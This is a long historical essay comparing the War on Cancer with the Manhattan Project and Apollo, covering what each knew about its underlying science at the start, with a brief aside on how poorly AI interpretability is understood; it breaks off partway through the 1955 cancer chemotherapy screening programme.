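# The War on Cancer and Missions Launched Before the Science Was Ready

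## What it means for a science to be ready for a mission

The War on Cancer is the popular name for the research effort that the United States expanded with the National Cancer Act of 1971. *Mission Possible?*, a look back at the campaign by the New York cancer centre Memorial Sloan Kettering, quotes President Richard Nixon's State of the Union speech that year, in which he asked for the same "concentrated effort that split the atom and took man to the moon". He was referring to the Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons during the Second World War, and Apollo, which landed two astronauts on the Moon in 1969. Both projects had a definite goal, a great deal of government money and pressure to finish fast, and both succeeded. The cancer programme also had a definite goal and a great deal of government money, but half a century later cancer is still one of the most common causes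 of death.

The usual explanation is that the comparison was wrong from the start. Craig Thompson, speaking as president of Memorial Sloan Kettering, said that putting a man on the Moon was mainly a feat of engineering because "NASA had all the necessary physics knowledge in hand" when it planned Apollo, whereas nobody understood enough of the basic science of cancer to engineer a solution. In *Moonshot Science*, the microbiologists Casadevall and Fang (2016) extend the argument to the bomb. Physicists had understood nuclear fission since the late 1930s, just as Apollo's planners could rely on Newton and on German missile work of the 1940s. Casadevall and Fang conclude that a moonshot succeeds when people understand the underlying science well enough to concentrate on engineering. Their main list has four successes (the bomb, the Moon, AIDS drugs and the human genome) and one failure, cancer,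 but they classified the cases after the outcomes were known. The rule may still be right, but it depends mostly on what counts as "well enough", and the people who use the contrast don't agree on what cancer research lacked.

Sol Spiegelman, a cancer researcher of the time, compared an all-out effort against cancer to trying to land on the Moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity, as quoted by the mathematician John D. Cook. Decades later, the cancer biologist Lewis Cantley told Time (2013) that Nixon's announcement was like announcing a Moon shot in 1820. By then, Newton's laws had been in print for more than 130 years, and an astronomer could have made a fair start on calculating the journey but had no rocket, radio or computer to make it with. Taken literally, which he may not have intended, Cantley's comparison describes a field that knows the basic laws but lacks the technology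 to use them, whereas Spiegelman's describes a field that doesn't yet know the laws.

### Three kinds of ignorance

Take an engineer who has to put a bridge across a river. Any of these might be lacking:

- **Laws.** Nobody knows how weight and tension travel through a structure, so nobody can say whether a given drawing would stand up.
- **Values.** The engineer has the equations but not the numbers that go into them, such as how much load this steel will bear or how deep the mud is.
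- **Know-how.** The equations and the numbers are both to hand and the drawing is sound, but no crew has ever sunk a pier in water that fast.

A manager can largely plan the work of finding missing values. The equations already show which quantities matter, so the manager can list the measurements, hire people to make them and estimate how long they will take. Missing know-how is harder to schedule, but money still helps, because a well-funded project can try several methods at once and keep whichever works. Theory will already have ruled out some hopeless ones. Missing laws are the hardest to plan for, because nobody can tell which measurements would matter. A larger budget pays for more guesses, some of which may be good.

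The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, which governments use to measure research spending, makes a related distinction between uncertainty about a project's cost and time and uncertainty about whether its objective can be achieved at all. Missing values and missing know-how mostly create doubt about cost and time, while missing laws create doubt about the objective itself. But a single unknown value can also determine whether a project is possible. A nuclear chain reaction continues only if each splitting atom releases, on average, at least one neutron that splits another. If no material had met that condition, physicists could not have built a bomb, even with a sound theory.

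*The Grand Challenges Discourse* (Kaldewey, 2017) recounts the historian of science Thomas Kuhn's view that scientists ordinarily work on puzzles. Kuhn gave a cure for cancer as an example of a pressing problem that might not be a puzzle, because it might have no solution.

Settled science is theory good enough to predict whether a design can work, and roughly what it will take, before anyone builds it. A 2016 commentary in Fortune, written from inside cancer research, argues that this ability was the key to Apollo. NASA's engineers had mathematical models of launches, landings and the effects of gravity on human tissue, and could use them to work out which tools they needed. Cancer researchers, according to the commentary, have nothing equivalent. Readiness is a broader idea: the degree to which a field's knowledge lets people plan for a practical goal and reach it. Scholars have proposed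 formal tests of readiness since the 1960s. Settled science gives a field readiness, but a field may also be able to become ready without it.

Medicine seldom has anything like Newton's laws, so "missing laws" there means, more loosely, that nobody knows what causes the disease or by what steps. Polio shows how little knowledge may be enough to develop a vaccine. The President's Cancer Panel (1975), a three-member body that reported to the White House on the cancer programme, described the science behind the polio vaccine as two pieces of knowledge: three identifiable viruses and no others cause the disease, and laboratories can grow those viruses in tissue culture. The Panel thought this knowledge made a vaccine inevitable. It fully accepted the critics' point that cancer research had no foundation like that of the Manhattan Project or the space programme, and wrote that this was why fundamental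 research was the cancer programme's largest expense.

Yet the same report describes doctors curing a large percentage of children with acute lymphocytic leukaemia, a cancer of the blood, when nobody could fully explain the disease. The economist Richard Nelson makes the general point that medicine can improve through better instruments and learning by doing, as well as through scientific understanding of the body. If he is right, a lack of known laws makes a medical goal hard to plan for but not impossible to reach, and Thompson's contrast explains less than it appears to.

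### Missions, grants and contracts

Mission-oriented research pursues a practical goal set in advance, usually with a budget and a deadline. The Manhattan Project and Apollo are the famous examples, but *Public R&D and social challenges* (Foray, Mowery and Nelson, 2012) describes them as unusual. Each aimed at one technological capability and ended once it had achieved that, and the government was both the only funder and the customer. The paper contrasts them with work on problems such as uncontrolled diseases, which has no natural end and whose results many private parties must decide whether to use. Even with perfect theory, then, a cancer programme would have looked less like Apollo than Nixon's sentence implied, so the state of the science may not explain the whole difference in outcome.

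Basic research aims to explain how something works, however the explanation is later used. Applied research also seeks new knowledge, but for a specific practical purpose. The OECD defines "basic" more strictly, as work with no particular application in view, so it adds a category of "oriented basic research" for scientists who expect their findings to help eventually with a recognised problem. A biologist who studies cell division with cancer funding fits this category. A mission can therefore consist largely of basic research, and disputes are usually about who chooses the research questions.

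That quarrel is often argued as a choice between grants and contracts. A grant pays for work that a scientist proposes, and a contract pays for work that the agency specifies. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, uses both, as does its National Cancer Institute (NCI). NICHD, the NIH's child-health institute, explains in *What is the difference between a grant and a contract?* that agency staff expect no substantial part in a project funded by a grant. With a contract, the agency buys specific research that it needs, and its staff monitor the work closely. The President's Cancer Panel reported that scientists in the 1970s tended to associate contracts with targeting and direction, and it favoured moving money towards grants partly for that reason. The association is only rough. NIH's *Types of Award Instruments* lists targeted research among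 the present uses of grants. Several eminent contract holders also told the Panel's chairman, Benno Schmidt, that they had met no unwarranted interference, among them Spiegelman, who made the remark about Newton.

### Cancer in outline

The human body has trillions of cells, which divide when the body needs new ones. Nearly every cell carries DNA, and a gene is a stretch of DNA that typically holds the recipe for a protein. A mutation is a change in the DNA. According to the National Cancer Institute's *What Is Cancer?*, the disease begins with mutations in the genes that control how cells grow and divide. Some mutations turn a normal growth gene into an oncogene, an altered or overactive gene that acts like a jammed accelerator and helps make the cell cancerous. Others disable genes that normally restrain cell division, or genes that repair DNA, which lets further mutations accumulate. The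 extra cells may form a lump, called a tumour. A benign tumour stays where it is, while a cancerous one invades nearby tissue and can start new tumours elsewhere in the body. Most people who die of cancer die of that spread.

A virus is genetic material in a protein coat, and it can multiply only inside a cell. Some viruses cause cancer, and in 1964 the NCI began a planned search for viruses that cause it in humans. The institute now lists viruses among several causes, including inherited mutations, tobacco smoke, other chemicals, sunlight, and copying errors when cells divide.

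It also counts more than 100 types of cancer. Each patient's cancer has its own combination of mutations, and cells within a single tumour can differ from one another. Polio, by contrast, was caused by three viruses. On the present understanding, a campaign against "cancer" targets a large family of diseases with a common pattern, and a treatment that works on one may do nothing for another. Nixon's advisers did not have this understanding. Harold Varmus and Michael Bishop found the first cancer-causing genes among the body's own genes only after the Act, though within ten years of it, as Thompson points out.

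### Neural networks and the people who take them apart

Artificial intelligence now has its own gap between what people want from the science and what they understand. A neural network is a computer program built from many simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies them by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes on a new number. The weights, also called parameters, start out more or less random. In training, a computer runs examples through the network, measures the error in the output and adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. A language model trains on passages of text, learning to predict what comes next. After enough repetitions, the network can produce essays and working software.

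A large modern AI system has hundreds of billions of parameters, according to TechSpot, and nobody chose their final values. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), Martin Wattenberg of Harvard, a co-author of the paper, compared the work to gardening, where a person can plant a tomato seed, water it and weed around it, and still have no idea how a tomato plant works.

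This is a peculiar sort of ignorance, because nothing is hidden. Whoever has the computer can inspect every simulated neuron and every connection, as the blog post Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* notes. No values are missing, and the arithmetic inside each unit is simple. What researchers lack is an account at the level on which people ask their questions: why the system refused a request, whether its answer is honest, what it will do in a situation that nobody has tested. (Cancer is similar up to a point. Every molecule in a tumour obeys known chemistry, and no oncologist can work out a treatment from that alone.)

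The difficulty arises even with a task a child can do. Researchers trained a small neural network to do modular addition, which is addition as on a clock face, where nine plus five makes two. A person would add the numbers and then subtract twelve. The trained network instead converted the numbers into waves and combined those, a method based on Fourier transforms. Sharkey and colleagues cite this as a strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect.

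Mechanistic interpretability seeks to explain a neural network's behaviour by studying its internal workings. Researchers commonly break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis, often by altering the part and watching what changes. They may also start with a concept, such as deception, and look for something inside the network that corresponds to it. Some hope to understand networks completely or nearly so, while others would settle for partial understanding that helps with a specific safety problem.

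An activation is the number that a unit in the network produces for a particular input, so it changes with every sentence, unlike parameters, which stay fixed after training. A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that the network represents, such as a passage being in French. Researchers first hoped to find one feature per neuron, but found that single neurons respond to several unrelated things. They therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that rewrites a set of activations as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary, hoping that each entry will match one feature. A circuit is a group of connected parts that together carry out a recognisable piece of the computation.

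A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect a concept from a model's activations. A steering vector is a list of numbers that they add to the activations to shift the output, for example towards politeness. Researchers can detect a concept without being able to control it. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) tested AI agents on this kind of research. Several agents found features that separated one kind of text from another almost perfectly, but very few of those features steered the output reliably.

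Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no satisfactory formal definition of a feature, even though researchers spend much of their time looking for features. Compared with bridge building, the field is short of laws. In an interview quoted by Futurism, Josh Batson of the AI company Anthropic, who coauthored the review, called the work "very much a biological type of analysis", unlike mathematics or physics.

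People concerned with AI safety want practical results from this research soon. For example, they want to monitor AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning, and companies are already selling these systems. The campaigners of 1971 were in a comparable position. Patients were dying, and scientists had no good account of what makes a cell malignant. What has happened to people who set urgent practical goals before the theory existed?

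## The Manhattan Project and Apollo: what was known at the start, 1938–1969

The Manhattan Project and Apollo are the missions people invoke most often, first for cancer and lately for AI. Both are supposed to have begun with the theory already in place. Martin and Halina argue in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* that the hard scientific work on the bomb was over before the project began in 1942, and that very little nuclear physics remained to do. This can be checked against the dates when the US government committed money to each project. On each date, physicists and engineers knew some things and were guessing at others.

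### Fission and the first $6,000

In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed hopes of practical power from the atom as "moonshine". His reason was that experimenters were bombarding nuclei with positively charged particles, which the positively charged nuclei repelled. According to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), a history for the US Department of Energy, only about one try in a million hit a nucleus. The neutron, which Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick had discovered in 1932, has no charge, so nuclei don't repel it. In 1934 Enrico Fermi began firing neutrons at one element after another, and split the uranium nucleus without realising it.

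In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found barium, a much lighter element, in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had broken roughly in half, releasing a huge amount of energy, and Frisch named the process fission. Physicists soon learned that a splitting uranium nucleus also releases neutrons, usually two, which might split other nuclei and set off a chain reaction.

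Natural uranium is more than 99% uranium-238, and about one atom in 140 is the slightly lighter uranium-235. In September 1939 Niels Bohr and John Wheeler published a theory of fission, and Bohr predicted that slow neutrons were splitting only the uranium-235. Fermi guessed that they were splitting the uranium-238. By March 1940 American experimenters had shown that Bohr was right. The theory could already predict a result that even Fermi had got wrong, but it was only six months old.

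The US government had made its first payment a month earlier, $6,000 to start buying graphite and uranium oxide for Fermi's attempt at a slow, controlled chain reaction. Fermi was confident about that experiment but thought a bomb was unlikely to work, and said in 1939 that there was "little proof that we were not pursuing a chimera". Experiments in the spring of 1940 did not settle whether even the slow reaction was possible. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's official account, described it as "not definitely proven" and even further from being disproven.

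### Eighty doublings

Physicists could still work out a good deal on paper. Suppose one nucleus splits and its neutrons split two more, those two split four, and so on. The *n*th step then splits 2ⁿ nuclei, so the 80th splits about 1.2 × 10²⁴. Physicists knew from chemistry that 6 × 10²³ atoms of uranium-235 weigh 235 grams, so 1.2 × 10²⁴ of them weigh about 470 grams.

The time is also easy to estimate. Early experiments at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, showed that uranium emits its neutrons in under a billionth of a second, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. A fast neutron then takes about ten billionths of a second to reach the next nucleus, so eighty steps take about 0.8 millionths of a second. With slow neutrons, each step would take much longer, and the metal would blow apart before many doublings had occurred.

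This sum explains why a few physicists became frightened so early, but it assumes that each fission leads to two more. Some neutrons escape through the surface and others are absorbed without splitting anything. A bigger lump loses a smaller share of its neutrons through the surface, so the reaction needs a minimum amount of uranium, the critical mass, to keep going. To calculate it, physicists needed to know how likely a fast neutron was to split a uranium-235 nucleus in its path. In early 1940 nobody had measured this, because nobody had a suitable sample of uranium-235.

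Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee at the University of Birmingham, had published a formula for the critical mass in 1939 without putting numbers into it. Around February 1940 Frisch, by then also at Birmingham, asked him what would happen with a large piece of pure uranium-235. They put rough guesses into the formula and got about 600 grams. The modern figure is about 46 kilograms, according to Reed (2025) in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, so their estimate was too low by a factor of more than 75. Most of the error came from their guess for the likelihood of fission, which was much too high. *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass* (2024) argues that the guess was not unreasonable at the time. A radius about four times too small is enough to produce an error this large, because the mass of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius.

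*Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* (Frisch and Peierls, 1940), sent to the British government, predicted an explosion equal to 1,000 tons of dynamite, which Reed calls very conservative. Frisch and Peierls admitted that nobody had ever built such a bomb, but said they were confident that the relevant physics was well established. On the whole they were right, though they estimated that a bomb needed 600 grams of a rare material when the correct figure was 46 kilograms. The error may even have helped, because 600 grams sounded like an amount a country at war could make. Nobody had yet separated a single gram, so a bomb that needed 46 kilograms might have seemed decades away.

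The British government's MAUD Committee, which grew out of the memorandum, raised the estimate to 10 kilograms in its July 1941 report. Its members thought existing aircraft could carry a bomb of that size and that it could be ready in about two years. American reviewers had been much less encouraging. In May, a National Academy of Sciences committee had said a bomb was certainly not possible before 1945, and had discussed bombs only in connection with slow neutrons, which would not have made an effective one. Gosling takes this as a clear sign of how much science was still missing. After seeing the British work, the Americans looked again and reported in November 1941 that a bomb would need between 2 and 100 kilograms.

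That range includes the right answer, but its upper end is fifty times its lower end, which is too wide for deciding how large a factory to build. In the summer of 1942, a group of theorists under Robert Oppenheimer concluded that a bomb would need about twice as much material as had been estimated six months earlier. The estimate was still changing because calculations were improving and measurements were inconsistent, not because the group had found a new law of nature.

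### One day before the reactor ran

The larger difficulty was getting the material. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 are chemically identical, and their masses differ by less than 1.5%, so separating them is slow. With the equipment of 1940, a single machine of one leading type would have needed 27,000 years to produce a gram of uranium-235. The alternative was plutonium, which Glenn Seaborg had identified in February 1941. A reactor could make it from the plentiful uranium-238, but no one had yet shown that a reactor could be built.

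In May 1942 the scientists running the programme had four methods, three for uranium and one for plutonium, and could not tell which was best. They recommended pushing all four towards full production. By November vibration problems had ruled out the centrifuge, which many had at first thought the best hope for separating uranium. The committees moved the other three straight to full scale, skipping the usual pilot plants. The Columbia University group working on one of these, gaseous diffusion, had not yet produced any uranium-235. The method depended on a metal barrier with millions of microscopic holes per square inch, and nobody knew how to manufacture one that would last.

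General Leslie Groves, the army engineer in charge, wanted the chemical company DuPont to build and run the plutonium plant. DuPont's managers pointed out that nobody knew whether the chain reaction would work. They said mass production of plutonium by 1945 was possible under the best of circumstances, but unlikely. On 1 December 1942, Groves instructed the company to begin design and construction anyway. The next afternoon, Fermi's stack of graphite and uranium produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction, at a power of half a watt, in a racket court under a stand at the University of Chicago's football ground.

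The order was less reckless than it looks, because the physicists had calculated beforehand that the completed stack would work. Groves had also spent several days in November checking with a committee of scientists that the experiment was safe and that reactors would in all probability make plutonium as predicted. The theory was settled enough to support these predictions, but it was much less useful for the question DuPont's managers faced, which was whether a factory would work.

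On 28 December Roosevelt approved the plants, with $500 million itemised in the report before him. The sums had risen as the evidence improved: $6,000 when a chain reaction was only a hope, $400,000 for one separation method in December 1941, a 1943 budget of some $85 million, and then the $500 million, four weeks after the first reactor. Martin and Halina's claim is fair for the last of these dates but plainly wrong for the first. The earlier money helped pay for the missing measurements.

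### The plutonium problem of 1944

One of those measurements came very late. When Roosevelt approved the plutonium plant, chemists had produced pure plutonium only in microscopic amounts. Los Alamos spent 1943 and early 1944 planning a plutonium bomb that used the simpler of two possible designs, while a small, little-noticed group worked on the other. Seaborg had warned that plutonium left in a reactor would absorb extra neutrons and partly turn into a heavier form, plutonium-240. Plutonium-240 splits spontaneously, and the neutrons it releases could start the chain reaction too early and ruin the explosion.

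By the summer of 1944 an experimental reactor in Tennessee had made enough plutonium for a proper test, which found plutonium-240 and showed that the simple design would not work. The project's leaders abandoned that design on 17 July. According to the Department of Energy's online history, the remaining design looked like "a long shot" that summer, but it was now the only way to use the plutonium from an enormous plant at Hanford, in Washington state. Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory in July, creating new divisions for the harder design. In August Groves gave the army's chief of staff a revised timetable, under which a plutonium weapon would be ready in the second quarter of 1945 only "if experiments proved satisfactory". The first test of the weapon took place in July 1945.

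This value was expensive to measure properly because the project had to build reactors first. Once physicists had it, they could tell from theory that the design would not work, without testing a bomb. A second design already existed, and uranium offered a separate route that the finding did not affect.

Good physics was not enough to produce a weapon. Fission was a German discovery, and German physicists worked on it throughout the war. Gosling writes that Germany was little nearer to a weapon in 1945 than in 1939, and that its government had little success in forming a coherent strategy.

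### The rocket equation

The theory behind Apollo was much older. President John F. Kennedy proposed a Moon landing to Congress on 25 May 1961. By then NASA had a report from a working group under George Low, who ran human spaceflight at its headquarters. Logsdon's *Project Apollo* quotes the report's conclusion that "no invention or breakthrough" was needed to make a safe landing feasible. Low's group expected a landing between 1968 and 1971, at a cost of $7 billion. The cost estimate was wrong, but Apollo 11 landed within that period, in July 1969.

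Low's confidence had a good deal to do with an equation that Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published in 1903. A rocket moves forward by throwing gas backward. If a rocket of mass *m* throws out a small mass *dm* at exhaust speed *v*ₑ, conservation of momentum means that its own speed rises by *v*ₑ *dm*/*m*. Adding up these gains, from the mass *m*₀ at the start of a burn to the mass *m*₁ at the end, gives

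Δ*v* = *v*ₑ ln(*m*₀/*m*₁)

where Δ*v* is the total change in speed and ln is the natural logarithm.

To leave a low orbit around the Earth for the Moon, a spacecraft must speed up by about 3.1 km/s. A good engine burning liquid hydrogen has an exhaust speed of about 4.1 km/s. So ln(*m*₀/*m*₁) = 3.1/4.1 ≈ 0.76, and *m*₀/*m*₁ = e^0.76 ≈ 2.1. For every tonne it sends to the Moon, the rocket must start the burn with 2.1 tonnes, of which 1.1 are propellant.

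A planner could do this calculation for an engine that did not exist yet, and use it to compare fuels. The F-1, the kerosene engine for the first stage of Apollo's Saturn V rocket, reached an exhaust speed of about 3.0 km/s at high altitude, based on performance figures in *Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines* (Oefelein and Yang, 1993). At that speed the same burn needs a mass ratio of 2.8, so each tonne sent to the Moon needs 1.8 tonnes of propellant. The first stage then has to lift the extra propellant off the ground, which takes still more fuel. NASA therefore wanted hydrogen for its upper stages, but engineers still had to work out how to store and pump it at minus 253°C. NASA's Robert Seamans told Kennedy in 1962 that the people building Centaur, the country's first attempt at a hydrogen rocket, had underestimated the difficulty threefold.

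The same arithmetic settled much of the argument about how to get to the Moon and back. Descending to the surface from lunar orbit and climbing back up each take about 2 km/s. With an exhaust speed of 3 km/s, the mass ratio for the round trip is e^(4/3), or about 3.8. Each kilogram that makes the trip down and back therefore requires nearly four kilograms in lunar orbit, before counting the extra tanks. A NASA (1961) study with a foreword by the engineer John Houbolt proposed saving a large amount of weight by leaving the return capsule and its propellant in orbit and sending down only a small lander. But the lander would then have to find the capsule and join up with it a quarter of a million miles from Earth, and in 1961 nobody had managed a rendezvous even in Earth orbit.

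NASA did not settle on this plan until mid-1962, a year after Kennedy's speech. One NASA history says that in May 1961 the agency was "not exactly sure" how it could carry out the mission. This conflicts with Low's report less than it seems to, because his group could show that some route was within reach of known technology without knowing which route was best. A uranium committee in 1940 could not have shown that a bomb was within reach of known technology.

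### What nobody knew in 1961

Even so, some scientists had doubts. According to NASA's historians, the Wiesner Committee's *Report to the President-Elect of the Ad Hoc Committee on Space* (1961) reflected widespread scepticism about the value of human spaceflight, and even about its feasibility. Jerome Wiesner, who chaired the committee and became Kennedy's science adviser, was still worried on 21 November 1962, when Kennedy met NASA's leaders in the Cabinet Room and taped the conversation. The John F. Kennedy Library's *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House* shows that NASA did not have everything under control.

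Engineers were designing a lunar lander without knowing whether the ground would hold it. "We don't know a damn thing about the surface of the Moon," Wiesner said. Seamans replied that Surveyor, an unmanned spacecraft, was supposed to find out in time to affect the design. By the time Surveyor landed in June 1966, the design was far advanced, but luckily the ground was firm.

James Webb, NASA's administrator, raised a different worry, that there were "real unknowns" about whether people could live in weightlessness. When Kennedy made his proposal, the longest anybody had spent in space was Yuri Gagarin's single orbit, which took less than two hours. A trip to the Moon and back would take more than a week, and nobody could predict from theory how the body would respond. NASA planned to find out by sending people up for longer and longer flights in a two-man spacecraft called Gemini. Brainerd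 Holmes, who ran the human spaceflight programme, admitted at the meeting that a bad result might force changes to Apollo. In December 1965 two astronauts spent nearly two weeks in orbit and came back in good health.

Engineers could use Newton's laws to calculate the manoeuvres for a rendezvous in orbit, but they still had to build the radar and the thrusters, and astronauts needed practice. They had to learn that speeding up towards a target ahead puts the craft into a higher orbit, where it falls behind. Two Gemini craft met in orbit in December 1965, and another docked with a target three months later.

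Guidance was similar in that the mathematics of the route was old, but the computer and instruments needed to follow it had to be small, light and very reliable. Webb told Kennedy that NASA and its contractors were still working out which guidance equipment to use. In Mercury, the first American human spaceflight programme, a failed transistor guidance system had led to the loss of a rocket. Hugh Dryden, Webb's deputy, gave that failure and a structural problem in the Atlas rocket as the two main reasons why a job scheduled for 18 to 24 months had taken 39.

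### The F-1 engine

The F-1 engine is the strongest evidence that Apollo did not rest entirely on known physics. Five of these engines lifted the Saturn V, and each burned about 2.6 tonnes of propellant a second. Work on the F-1 had begun in the mid-1950s, before NASA existed. Designers could calculate with high confidence how the shape of the combustion chamber and nozzle would affect performance, but they could not calculate whether the propellant would burn steadily.

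An injector, a metal plate about a metre across, sprayed fuel and liquid oxygen into the combustion chamber through a pattern of holes. Sometimes a small disturbance in the burning set off a pressure wave, which made the propellants burn unevenly, and this in turn strengthened the wave. In 44 full-scale tests between January 1959 and May 1960, this happened spontaneously 20 times. The pressure swings were larger than the average pressure in the chamber, and the burning damaged the face of the injector every time.

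In October 1962 NASA and the engine's maker, Rocketdyne, began an all-out effort called Project First. Engineers picked their three most promising injectors, and all three turned out to be unstable. Over the next four years they ran about 2,000 full-scale tests, or around ten a week. They tried 14 basic patterns of holes and 15 arrangements of baffles, which are metal walls that stick out from the injector and divide its face into compartments. The Aircraft Engine Historical Society's *U.S. Manned Rocket Propulsion Evolution* counts 210 different injector designs. To guide the search, engineers also watched combustion in a chamber with transparent walls and tested a smaller engine, the H-1, which was never reliably stable without baffles. More than 90% of the full-scale tests went to one family of designs.

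A smooth run did not prove that an engine's design was stable, so the engineers set off a small explosive charge inside the engine while it was running. The charge weighed less than a gram and roughly doubled the pressure for an instant. The disturbance died away if the design was good, and grew or persisted if it was bad. By September 1966 the engine had qualified to carry astronauts.

Nobody had a full theory of why the winning design worked, even a generation later. In 1993, Oefelein and Yang still described a lack of knowledge about the fundamental mechanisms, and they thought the record of full-scale tests was the best guide available to designers. The basic laws of gas flow and chemistry had been known all along, but the spray, droplets and turbulence interacted in too complicated a way for anyone to make predictions from those laws.

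Trial and error worked here under conditions that do not hold everywhere. A bad injector usually failed within seconds, the instruments showed the failure clearly, and the engineers could bolt on another and try again. They could also use the charge to provoke the rare failure they feared instead of waiting for it to happen in flight.

### What the two projects cost

The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* presents the two budgets on a comparable basis. In the table, the early Apollo estimate is by Low's group, as reported by Logsdon, and the other figures are from the Congressional Research Service.

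| | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Budget years | 1942–1946 | 1960–1973 |
| Total cost at the time | $2.2 billion | $19.4 billion |
| Total in 2008 dollars | $22 billion | $98 billion |
| Early estimate | $148 million | $7 billion |
| Peak share of federal spending | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Peak share of GDP | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Neither project dominated the economy, even at its peak. Wellerstein (2013) calculates in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project* that the bomb cost a little under 1% of what the United States spent on the Second World War. The Congressional Research Service dates the bomb's peak spending to 1946, but this is probably a mistake. A graph by Wellerstein in the Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* puts the peak around 1944. That date fits the table better, because 1% of federal spending equals 0.4% of GDP only if federal spending is about two-fifths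 of GDP, as it was in 1944 but not in 1946.

Converting old dollars is also less exact than it looks. The Planetary Society's *Artemis vs. Apollo* puts Apollo's cost up to the first landing at about $290 billion in 2025 dollars. The Congressional Research Service's total for the whole programme, adjusted for ordinary inflation since 2008, is only about half that, so the two estimates must cover different costs or use different price adjustments.

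The bomb cost about 15 times its first official estimate, and Apollo nearly three times Low's, but several other early forecasts for Apollo were higher. A committee under the chemist Donald Hornig had told President Eisenhower in December 1960 that a landing would cost $26–38 billion on top of $8 billion for the preparatory flights, and Dryden warned Kennedy in April 1961 that catching up with the Soviets might take $40 billion and a crash programme like the Manhattan Project. At the taped meeting in 1962 Webb said that the lunar programme would cost less than $20 billion, and it did. No one in the bomb project could have forecast its cost that accurately 18 months in.

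Both projects also had unusually generous government funding. Congressional leaders gave the bomb nearly unlimited funds in 1944 while knowing almost nothing about it. Kennedy told Webb that he was "not that interested in space", that the country needed to find out about other things too, including cancer, and that the point of the money was to beat the Soviets. Governments funding projects on these terms will pay for three factories when they need one and accept odds that DuPont's managers thought poor, so the projects' success doesn't prove that the odds were good.

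### Which kinds of ignorance

By the time the large sums arrived, the bomb project mostly lacked numerical values and manufacturing know-how. Physicists knew which quantities they needed, such as the critical mass and the rate of spontaneous fission in plutonium, and spent 1940 to 1944 measuring and recalculating them. The missing know-how was in factory production, where Groves could pay for several methods at once.

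Apollo mainly lacked know-how, in rendezvous, guidance and liquid hydrogen. It also lacked a value for the strength of the lunar surface. The other two problems came from a lack of something like laws. Doctors had no theory to predict the effects of a week of weightlessness, and engineers had no usable theory of combustion in a large rocket engine. The programme managed without these theories because each question was narrow and a test could answer it directly. Doctors could see that two astronauts had come back healthy without explaining how the body adapts to weightlessness.

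"Settled science" describes Apollo rather well but the bomb only in part. From about the middle of 1941, physicists could say with fair confidence that a uranium bomb would work. But they had no good estimate of what building one would take until they had nearly finished, and in 1944 one of their plutonium designs turned out to be unworkable. Newton's laws were more than 270 years old when Kennedy spoke, whereas fission had been discovered only four years before Roosevelt approved the plants, and its theory was barely three years old.

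The science behind the bomb was young, so the bomb is poor evidence that missions must wait for mature theory. A sensible review of nuclear physics in 1937 would have found no route to a weapon, yet four years later the MAUD Committee had described one. The history gives less support to the idea that money can produce the missing theory. The government paid for most of the measurements after 1940 and for all of the factories, but the discovery that justified this spending came from two chemists in Berlin who were trying to find out what uranium turned into when neutrons hit it.

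## How the National Cancer Act came about, 1955–1971

The people who wanted a Moon shot for cancer thought they already had good leads. By the late 1960s, doctors were keeping children with leukaemia alive for years instead of months, and virologists could give a mouse cancer by injecting it with a filtered liquid. The National Cancer Institute had built a large planned programme around each. The argument in 1971 was therefore partly about whether the government should greatly expand work it was already doing.

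### Three mouse tumours

Until the late 1930s doctors could treat cancer only with surgery and radiation. During the Second World War, army researchers found that nitrogen mustard, a chemical relative of mustard gas, could produce brief remissions in some cancers of the blood and lymph system. In 1948 Sidney Farber, a Boston doctor, reported that aminopterin had produced remissions in children with acute leukaemia. The drug blocks folic acid, a vitamin that dividing cells need. The children relapsed, but nobody had seen a drug do so much against the disease before.

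Rettig (1977), in *Cancer Crusade*, a history of the Act based on more than sixty interviews, describes Farber showing slides to a Senate subcommittee in April 1953. One showed a small boy still in excellent condition 45 months after his treatment began. The senators suggested an "engineered" search for cancer drugs, like the wartime work on penicillin and malaria. Farber was among those who wanted something larger but much less directed, which is odd given what he asked for later. A committee agreed that central control would put scientists off, and the NCI settled for voluntary cooperation.

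That arrangement lasted until April 1955, when the NCI, under pressure from the Senate, set up the Cancer Chemotherapy National Service Center. The centre's staff collected large numbers of chemicals and tested each on tumours transplanted into animals. If a chemical slowed a tumour, they checked how poisonous it was to animals, worked out a safe dose for people, and then arranged trials in patients at several hospitals.

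The animal tumours were the weak point. Nobody could tell from a chemical's structure whether it would be a good cancer drug, so the staff needed a stand-in for human cancer, and in 1955 they chose three mouse tumours. These were useful only if drugs that acted on them also tended to act on some human tumours, and finding that out took years of trials. Engineers testing the F-1 rocket engine, by contrast, usually knew within seconds that an injector was bad. Stuart Sessoms, the centre's second chief, told the NCI's advisers in 1960 that it was "fantastic to expect" three mouse tumours to predict results for dozens or hundreds of human diseases. The centre then added more tumours from mice, rats and hamsters.

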